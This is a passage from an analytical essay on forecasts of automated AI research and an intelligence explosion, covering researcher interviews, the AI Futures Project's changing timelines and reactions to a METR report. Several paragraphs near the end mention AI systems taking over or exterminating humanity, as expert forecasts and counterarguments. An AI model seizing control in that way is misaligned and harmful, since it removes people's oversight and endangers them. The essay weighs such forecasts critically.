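Interests other than money can also influence experts, as the interviews by Field and colleagues show. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

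| View expressed in the interview | Researchers, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| Companies or governments will increasingly keep the best research systems for themselves | 17 |
| Technical constraints are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good ideas and carrying them out are separate abilities | 15 |
| A shortage of compute could limit progress | 11 |
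| AI systems cannot achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Nearly everyone in the last row declined to rule out the possibility, but a person can do that without having any reason to expect it. The first row is better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously, although people may call a risk severe because of the stakes rather than the probability. Most of them also saw technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

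Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. The division wasn't complete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea of a sudden breakthrough.

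Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen many supposed limits disappear, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some also pointed out that companies have to impress investors. People who believe in fast progress often leave universities for these companies, so the two groups would differ even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

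The sample is too small and too selective to show what the field believes. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who find the subject silly were probably less willing to spend an hour on it. A single author drew up the categories, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

The interviews are more useful as a record of what researchers said in advance would change their minds, which came up in 22 of them. A nonprofit researcher wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, and a professor in China wanted to see it write 10,000 lines of code with no errors. Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold productivity gain, and the Riemann proof consists of 17 million correct lines of Lean. Neither result fully meets the standard the researcher set, because people overestimate their own gains and a program can check Lean in a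 way that it can't check ordinary software.

### One group's changing dates

Floridi has called belief in the Singularity irrefutable, on the grounds that reason and evidence don't constrain it. The AI Futures Project is a good test of this charge because it publishes its forecasts, grades them and explains its revisions. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, advised readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the scenario's lead author, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was 2028.

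AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and his colleague Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when human-level AI will arrive. They now define this as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some older forecasts used looser definitions. The last row adds their April 2026 revision.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
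|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The later dates of the following winter came mainly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the expected date for fully automated coding three to five years later, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The old model had a programming error, and it had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to software research, which is one of Thorstad's main objections. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the compute that experiments need added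 about another. The group acknowledges that many of the new model's inputs are guesses.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then compared the scenario with events. They calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. By July, new data had raised the main estimate to about 75% as well.

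The 65% average can hide the quantity that matters most, which is uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mostly from things like test scores and data centre construction. Someone on the scenario's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that the products are useful, but an intelligence explosion depends on uplift. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that uplift was behind, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

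In spring 2026 the forecast dates moved closer again. Time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of the five and a half the group had assumed, and a new Claude model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the level he thought automated coding required. In August the AI Futures Project (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the part of the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in their fastest model, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually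 all tasks before 2028. This is still a lower standard than Good's, which requires a machine to surpass everyone by a wide margin.

These revisions are a good answer to the charge that evidence makes no difference. The group moved its dates later when it found mistakes and earlier when progress sped up, and it gave its reasons each time. But someone can respond to evidence and still hold a view that no event would refute. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that full automation of coding would come after 2085, so six decades without it would not have proved him wrong.

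The probabilities for nearer dates are easier to test. The August model failed in November because its prediction was too low. The forecast for 2027 will fail if AI companies still need their best researchers when 2028 begins, though people may then argue about whether a deliberate slowdown was the reason. A group that moves its dates back and then forward by years is not dogmatic, but any one of its dates deserves little confidence.

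### Changes of mind after METR's report

Others changed their minds in the same fortnight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been the best-known advocate of a slow transition, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. By 19 November the news had reached the defence press, where *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

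Mowshowitz changed his forecast less. He puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also complains that the changes were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. He thinks METR's report persuaded people largely because it came from outside the companies.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more inclined to think that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a faster pace today is only indirect evidence for that.

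The people who were not persuaded gave very different reasons. The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and draws attention away from ordinary harms. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes one of Marx's talks, where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. Wennerberg thinks the forecasters are sincere. Marx's explanation fits the AI Futures Project badly, since the group wants AI companies to pause or slow down. Also, a forecast can be correct even if it is self-interested.

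Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, says in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that he has always assumed a machine could be better than the best humans at just about everything. But he doubts that one could exterminate humanity any time soon, because moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and a coordinated worldwide attack would be very hard to prepare in secret. If he is right, ultraintelligence may be less dangerous than many people fear, but no less plausible. Tadepalli's argument that extra chips explain much of Anthropic's acceleration challenges November's forecasts more directly, because it concerns the measurement behind them.

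The new forecasts add less evidence to that measurement than they would if they were independent. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to announce a change of mind if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Six independent announcements would multiply the odds of an explosion by 2⁶, or 64. If all six experts were reacting to the same report, and would all have been misled if it was wrong, the announcements would multiply the odds by only about two. The multiplier in November was probably much closer to two. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single influence, and Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were all responding to it. The forecasters also read each other's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before she published it, and the AI Futures Project used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods.

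Even when different methods agree, some of them rely on figures from the same company. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One started from Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity, and another from the company's ratings of how much of its research AI had automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate their gains, several of these methods will be wrong in the same direction.

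Some of the evidence doesn't depend on METR's report. Field and colleagues finished their interviews more than a year before it, and anyone can check the mathematical proofs. But neither the interviews nor the proofs measure how fast AI is improving AI. On that question, METR's testimony is the hardest to replace, because it draws on the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.
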